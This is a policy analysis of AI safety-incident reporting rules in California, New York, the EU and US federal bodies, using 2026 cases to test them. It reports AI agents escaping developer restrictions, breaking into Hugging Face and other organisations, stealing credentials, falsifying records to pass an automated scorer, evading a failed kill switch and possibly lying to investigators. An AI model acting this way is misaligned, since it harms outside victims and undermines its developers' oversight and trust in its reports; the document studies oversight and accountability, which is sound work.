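New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, and will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, its main addition is an annual independent audit of compliance, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find incidents that a company had missed or decided not to report.

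Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. This makes compliance simpler for developers, but a near miss that falls outside California's definition also falls outside the other two.

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents". It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

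This definition covers more kinds of harm than California's, and property damage well below $1 billion can count. The loss of a hospital's only patient records might well qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure, even if no patient were hurt. But harm must still occur, so the developer would not have to report the case in which the technician cut the hospital agent's connection in time.

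Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The first report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it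 resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company can therefore give a warning before it has established the cause, which often takes much longer.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Their providers must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the rules. This duty often falls on a company that builds a product with someone else's model, while Article 55 applies to the model's developer. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 applies to little so far.

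| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | How fast | To whom | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in the 24-hour cases | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only some cases of deception by a model |
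| EU, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| EU, Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, with a category for cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 | No, but a serious cyberattack can count without physical harm |
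| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority where it happened | No |

### Applying California's law to the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole passwords and private code. They injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach therefore depended on the fourth. That month, Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against each element of that definition, though outsiders still knew little about what the agents had done.

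The first element is deception against the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought it might be present, because the agents had got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody had yet said publicly whether they tried to hide what they did.

The evidence became stronger on 26 August, when the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified some of their records. OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were meant for the automated scorer, but this argument is weak if the scorer was part of how OpenAI checked its models. OpenAI has a stronger argument that the agents' route onto the internet doesn't qualify. The law requires that the model use deception to subvert controls or monitoring, and the agents got out largely by exploiting weaknesses in software, which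 is not the same as deceiving someone.

The next element excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but not everything that happens during a test. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to make the agents falsify records or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it more dangerous in some way, and a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. Hundreds of agents took part, which makes a larger attack easier to imagine. The law doesn't specify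 how large an increase is material or what to measure it against, so a developer could reasonably decide either way.

California's officials decided that the breach didn't qualify. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later. In September, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

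The spokesperson has a reasonable case for a reporting threshold, since reports of every minor intrusion could bury the important ones. But the reply doesn't explain why this breach should fall below that threshold. Unlike in an ordinary intrusion, the intruders were the AI company's own models, which had already escaped the company's restrictions more than once.

The timing also shows a problem with the definition. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. The best public evidence of deception appeared 22 days later. OpenAI could see its own records earlier, but it would still have had to investigate them to know whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require developers to have it before they report.

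State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested. The duty to report would not have depended on deception, although people could still have argued about whether the risk had increased.

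A wider definition would have helped Hugging Face only with a short deadline. OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had control of its internal software service. If SB 53 had required a report whenever agents took control of a developer's system, even if nobody was hurt, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began, which would have given officials little time to understand the report and warn anyone. If OpenAI had reported the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, even a 15-day deadline would have left a month before the attack.

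### Would the EU rules have covered it?

The EU's rules fit the breach better, but not perfectly. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The theft of private code might count as serious harm to property, and any loss of personal data might breach laws that protect fundamental rights, but the published facts are not enough to establish either.

The closest match is the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the code, so if that deadline applied, it had until 25 July to send a first report. OpenAI could argue that the code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cyberattacks.

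The Act may also not cover the main model in the attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market and generally excludes models used purely internally, unless that use affects people's rights. OpenAI was already selling the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the Commission a stronger argument that the rules applied.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by the AI governance research group GovAI. This doesn't prove that it had to, because a company unsure of its duties has good reason to report anyway, especially as the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. GovAI also notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report, or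 require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The EU's rules probably didn't require OpenAI to report the warning signs of May and June, because OpenAI didn't know of any serious harm at that stage. Those signs could have helped prevent the breach, which the rules may have required OpenAI to report.

### The White House demand

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for overseeing advanced models included no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though officials presented the final version to the industry after the Hugging Face breach.

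The administration's position changed on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Donald Trump had set up five days earlier, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional", and their statement applied to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

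The statement did not define an incident, so a company could not tell whether near misses counted. It warned that the task force would not tolerate delay, but it gave no penalties, means of enforcement or legal basis for a new duty. It referred to an agreement that several AI companies had signed at the White House in September. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, that agreement commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. The article also points out that the task force is not a regulator.

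Companies may still comply, because the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unsafe or misleading products, and a senior Pentagon official. A company that ignored them would be taking a risk, even if it had broken no identifiable rule.

The task force has 120 days to make recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline would be 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safeguards). The White House did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules in its account of the first meeting. Two days later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a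 reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

By mid-November, the task force was instead urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage companies to report more, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg report.

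### A federal definition that includes near misses

The day after the task force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

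The guidance also defines a "control near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for companies to tell the three agencies about both.

This definition fits the events of 2026 much more easily than California's. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident whether or not the agents deceived anyone. The unauthorised internet access in May was probably one too, and the first agent's failed attempt to get online might have been a near miss. If the guidance had existed and OpenAI had chosen to follow it, the company would have had reason to tell the agencies weeks before the attack.

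The definition doesn't fit misuse well. According to Hoefer, an event doesn't count as a control incident if its main cause is an adversary directing the agent. This would exclude tricking a model into helping with a biological weapon, or using one to write propaganda. Michael's planned system may cover more of these cases, since it includes jailbreaks.

SB 53 can give federal guidance some legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the document is at least as strict and is intended to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead, and would violate California law if it broke the document's terms. The October guidance might not qualify because, although it is stricter about near misses, it does not use the state's four categories. Even if it qualified,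 a developer that preferred the narrower state rules could keep following them.

### Attempts to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing, so that they would notice serious events such as break-ins or access to confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

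Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that new companies often could not absorb such costs. California could limit the damage to competition by applying a monitoring duty only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold it already uses.

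Whatever OpenAI's motives, its proposal addresses a real gap in the law. A duty to monitor could shorten the time companies take to discover incidents, which a reporting deadline can't. But it would do little for early warning unless companies also had to report what they found.

On 18 November, Newsom published non-binding recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). When Mission Local asked Newsom's office in September about the law's failure to cover the breach, a spokesperson replied that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats changed. But the law's required annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only which models and developers the law should apply to, so legislators will have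 to take up the definition of a critical safety incident separately.

Members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills that would require incident reporting, but Tam wrote in November that none had become law. Companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after a breakout, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), published on 30 November by the Center for European Policy Analysis.

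The elections that month may improve the chances of a federal law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the results, Rob Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He is less sure of this than of support for protecting models from theft. The main obstacle is a presidential veto. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

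The lack of a federal reporting duty limits what the United States can tell other countries. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for their governments to inform each other about AI incidents. Delo argues that leading companies in both countries don't give their governments the information needed for such a channel.

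## Will companies report what they find?

Nearly all the laws on AI incidents depend on developers to report their own failures. A developer that admits its agents broke into another company can expect lawsuits, bad press and questions from regulators, all of which it may avoid by keeping quiet.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, according to Mission Local. But staying silent would also have been risky, because Hugging Face had already told the police and the public about the attack. OpenAI came forward five days later, before anyone else named it. In the German wiki case, OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after journalists had reported it, so it got bad press and no credit for openness.

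### When silence is cheaper

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company R in legal claims, lost business and staff time. If the company says nothing, there is a chance d that the incident comes out anyway. It then pays R plus an extra cost P for having hidden it. On average, silence is cheaper when:

d × (R + P) < R

If R is $10 million and P is $1 million, the most California can fine a large developer for one violation, silence is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above about 91 per cent. If P is $90 million, reporting is cheaper whenever that chance is above 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and P includes more than fines. A developer that sells to banks and governments could lose far more than $1 million if its customers stopped trusting what it said.

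Companies respond to reporting duties and to the gaps in them. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

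Vague wording also creates gaps in reporting. Some American carmakers denied that safety defects existed or gave confusing answers when it was unclear which documents about defects they had to hand over. One of them later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers at least as much room for interpretation.

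### How a duty to report can reward looking less

A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and reporting laws generally don't punish it for not knowing. Two developers might each have agents that take 100 unauthorised actions a year. One monitors its agents closely and finds 60 of the actions, while the other hardly looks and finds five. If both report everything they find, the careful developer appears 12 times as dangerous. Something like this could have happened in 2026, when Anthropic searched its old test records and had to explain the break-ins it found, while a developer that never searched would have had nothing to explain.

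The same incentive affects what companies write down. Wei and Heim note that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used in court. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting relies partly on a claim that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to call the police. A lawyer advising another AI company might conclude that its staff should put fewer such recommendations in writing.

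The most direct remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, and the EU's Code of Practice already has a similar requirement. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, companies that sign the code must check news reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The documentation rule makes it harder for companies to avoid trouble by keeping no records. A regulator would find it more difficult to judge whether a company has searched its own logs thoroughly, and would need to set minimum requirements, such as how often to search and for what.

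Another approach is to make reporting less risky. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court. Stated intentions may not predict behaviour, but these fit experience with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers pilots confidentiality and some protection from punishment.

Such protection may not be enough to persuade companies, though. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a copy of the aviation system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar trouble with AI developers, which compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

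Immunity also has to be narrow. If filing a report protected a company from every claim about the incident, victims could not win compensation from it. A better rule would keep the report itself out of court and leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The rule should not protect a company that knowingly files a false report.

Whistleblower protections instead raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. However, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while repairing a server might not qualify. Labour unions help run some aviation programmes and could support a worker in that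 position, but AI companies have almost no unions.

Victims and other outsiders can also expose what a company has hidden, if they have somewhere to send their evidence. Wei and Heim found that not all developers offer the public a way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. Better forms would take little effort to create and would make it harder for a developer to claim that it didn't know about the harm.

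### What crash reports revealed about automated cars

Since June 2021, the United States has had compulsory incident reporting for one kind of AI, automated cars. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving cars that drive themselves or cars with "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

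The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives a company five days to report a crash if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and somebody died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling. The same deadline applies if an airbag inflated or, for self-driving cars, if a vehicle had to be towed away. Companies report many of the less serious crashes of self-driving cars once a month. NHTSA publishes most of the information, but companies can ask it to keep a few details confidential, including the written description of the crash. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

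The order makes it hard for a company to claim ignorance once anyone has told it about a crash. A company has "notice" when it receives an allegation from any source, including a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked whether the allegation is true. Under a similar rule for AI, the reporting deadline would run from when a victim complained or an employee warned of a problem, rather than from when the company's leaders accepted that something serious had happened.

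But the order doesn't make companies look for crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and their makers may never hear about a crash. Companies must update their reports if they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it. They also don't have to say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

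Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, complained that the 2025 version reduced the requirements when it should have strengthened them. For example, makers of Level 2 cars no longer have to report a crash just because a car needed towing. NHTSA could have rewarded better monitoring, or at least required a minimum level of it, but did neither.

Even so, the reports have helped the regulator act. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether driverless taxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were cautious enough around pedestrians. It had received two crash reports under the order and found two public reports of Cruise cars moving too close to people on pedestrian crossings. The order requires a report only after a physical impact, so NHTSA had to learn of the near misses from public reports. Cruise filed a recall on 7 November.

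Complying with the order has not taken much work. NHTSA estimates in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, about as much as ten people working full-time.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

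According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video of the whole event the day after the crash. It then filed a written report that covered events only until the car first stopped, leaving out the dragging. A second report, on 11 October, also left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports. When Cruise reviewed its older reports, it found four more that needed further details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

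Cruise paid NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of closer supervision. In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Cruise would pay a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reports that California's utilities regulator had also fined Cruise $112,500 over the incident, and that the injured woman reportedly received $8 million to $12 million from General Motors.

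The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement. Cruise lost far more in other ways. In the Associated Press article *NHTSA*, Chapman (2024) reports that California took away Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. Some of these losses would have followed from the crash even if Cruise had been fully honest, so they don't show how much Cruise lost by the omission.

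NHTSA had the video, so anyone there who watched it to the end would have seen the dragging. But an agency that receives many reports has to rely on written summaries to decide which cases need attention. This problem would be worse with AI, because a developer could hand over millions of lines of logs and still leave the most important event out of its summary, and regulators would have no short video to show them what happened.

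Cruise was also unusually likely to be caught, because the crash happened on a public street, the victim survived, and there was a recording. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's test, there may be no outside witness. By the formula above, the penalty for hiding such an incident would have to be much larger to have the same effect.

### What AI companies tell one another

AI developers have a private arrangement for warning each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. The forum first tried this with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies can use the information only for safety and security, and the forum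 set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

In May 2026, the forum called the first year's results "promising" and said the agreement had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no examples or figures. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of working attacks on AI safeguards would help attackers. But the forum could publish how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they sent them, and how many had led to a change, without revealing their contents.

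The agreement was 14 months old when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. That event seems to fit the agreement's third category. There is no public sign that OpenAI used the agreement to warn the other members, and Anthropic began searching its own test records only after OpenAI disclosed the event publicly in July.

As a stronger incentive to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers that contribute some. But this would withhold warnings from developers that don't join, including careless ones whose customers may need the protection most. For an urgent danger, it would be better to warn everyone.

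The Future of Life Institute looked for public evidence of how each company reports serious incidents. Its comparison, which includes documents up to October 2025, lists "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute also said the details of how companies were using the forum's agreement were "unclear". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made some commitments to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, which is different from reporting incidents.

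A company that published no policy may still have had an internal one. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for AI safety incidents and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed to have a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular dangers. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. China's rules also require developers to report unlawful content, though this has more to do with controlling information than preventing disasters.

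California's law has taken effect since the comparison, but outsiders still can't tell how well it works, partly because the reports are exempt from public records requests. At the legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

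OpenAI went further than the law required when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the work and published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, including the falsified records. They also called the exercise an excellent precedent.

However, OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs of May, and almost all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned repairs would work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI had known and when.

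OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators could say whether they thought it had removed anything important, and they noted one such removal, of some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They could not run that model themselves. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out or check its claims.

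The public has good independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but because of these limits it has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff did in May and June. The staff's actions matter more for early warning, because they concern why people who had seen the danger did not stop it. A company that invites investigators in can always restrict them this way, and investigators who refuse the terms learn nothing.

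METR has proposed a much wider investigation of such incidents that would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and test whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Why companies object to fast, broad reporting

The same investigation supports some of the companies' objections. The agents' main message board held about 1.2 million entries, and the investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them far too long for a person to read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

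Their understanding also kept changing. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice for more data and revised their report substantially each time. Any developer that had to explain an incident this large within a few days would probably get some of it wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if deadlines are set as though the company already knows the cause.

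This is a good argument against demanding a full explanation quickly, but not against a short first notice. On 20 July, OpenAI knew enough to tell Hugging Face that the stolen passwords were in its agents' files, although it could not yet explain why. NHTSA accepts incomplete first reports and expects companies to update them, and Wei and Heim suggest the same approach for serious AI incidents. The law should treat an honest early mistake differently from what Cruise did, so companies don't delay warnings until their lawyers are sure of every detail.

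Very short deadlines can also be wasteful. NHTSA used to require reports of the most serious crashes within one day, so companies needed staff available on weekends and holidays. The agency often didn't follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway, so it changed the deadline to five days. That was sensible for crashes that were already over, but five days would be too long for agents that are still running, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three.

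Companies also worry about reporting the same event many times. Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlapped. AI developers already face different deadlines in California, New York and the EU. A single form that every authority accepted would save work without giving developers more discretion over whether to report.

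Finally, public disclosure can hurt victims. If OpenAI had published how its agents got into Hugging Face before Hugging Face had closed the gaps, other attackers could have used them. A small organisation may also not want the public to know that its defences failed. These are reasons to delay publishing the details, but not to delay telling the victim, who needs them to repair the damage. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal, for example, did nothing to protect Australia.

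## Who can act on a report in time, and what rule would help them?

The best evidence that an AI incident report can lead to prevention is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure, on 21 July 2026, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It halted the tests on 23 July after finding suspicious records, identified three break-ins the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Hamit (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had missed the earliest break-in, which dated from April, for at least 85 days, but found it within three days of OpenAI's disclosure.

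The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. A victim in that position can change its passwords once someone tells it what happened, but might otherwise never know it needs to.

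The search also found a shared cause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, these three break-ins and the January one that Anthropic found later all happened in tests built by the same outside company. A misconfiguration had left the models online although their instructions said they were in a simulation. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because of an independent testing company's mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). When several developers depend on one supplier, a single report can lead to a repair that protects them all. Anthropic now requires testing partners to meet certain conditions before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards. Google's September disclosure is weaker evidence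 that one report leads to another, since Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In August, it said that a significant number of other tasks would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. When it announced the pauses, some of those parts were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic then signed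 an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI had offered its investigators.

### Incidents after the warning

Nobody can say how many incidents the searches and pauses prevented. They probably prevented some, because correcting the misconfigured tests removed a known cause. But other incidents followed, some within days.

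The UK AI Security Institute's agents began taking unauthorised actions online on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests. Most of those actions came from an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not announce the halt until 30 July, and it is unclear whether the company told the institute sooner. In August, another Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic had acted on the kind of incident it had just seen. The pauses it has described covered hacking tests and risky training, so it is not clear that they would have stopped a model from filling in public forms.

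On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Almost 90 per cent of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. In the incidents from the summer, most of the known delay came before anyone at the company noticed. As monitoring improves, the time people take to act will make up more of the delay.

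### Tens of thousands of cases

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total combines very different cases, including failed attempts and some tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Her anonymous sources expected the total to grow.

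Such a total is not very surprising, because developers run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more in testing. A model that misbehaved in 5 per cent of 500,000 runs would produce 25,000 cases. People would then have to review them, which would take about seven people a year at half an hour per case, or more than 100 people at a full day per case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company's review was slower than he wanted and said it was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs".

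A company can avoid most of this work by grouping cases with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues propose matching incidents by technical fault, by the capability involved or by the circumstances, and then judging the severity of each group as a whole. If 4,000 of the 25,000 cases came from one wrong network setting, staff could investigate a few of them thoroughly and count the rest. But they might put a new danger in a familiar group. For example, OpenAI's staff could easily have filed the first notes on the agents' message board under cheating. Staff should therefore separately review any case in which an agent affected an outsider, even if it seems to fit an existing group.

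### What the agencies can do

Few government offices could handle even a small share of these cases. In January 2025, the Trump administration abolished the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks. It also cut a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and has proposed further cuts, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). That agency is one of three meant to receive voluntary reports of agents escaping control.

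Arnold and Llerena warn that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. California already has more workplace accident cases than its staff can investigate. According to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3*, the state had filled nine posts in its bureau for criminal investigations of these accidents by August 2024 and has budgeted for 14 more, but the bureau says it can investigate only some of its 2,300 to 2,800 cases a year. Reading an AI company's notice takes far less time than a criminal investigation, but working out why hundreds of agents attacked a company could easily take as long as one.

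An office with enough experts may still lack the power to stop anything. California can fine a developer that fails to report, but Governor Newsom has only recommended giving the state power to order a shutdown. The White House task force has cited no legal basis for its demands. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but this power is designed for models on the market and would be hard to use against an internal test that might be over in three days. In August, members of Congress were working on a bill for an AI "kill switch", according to Lieu's website.

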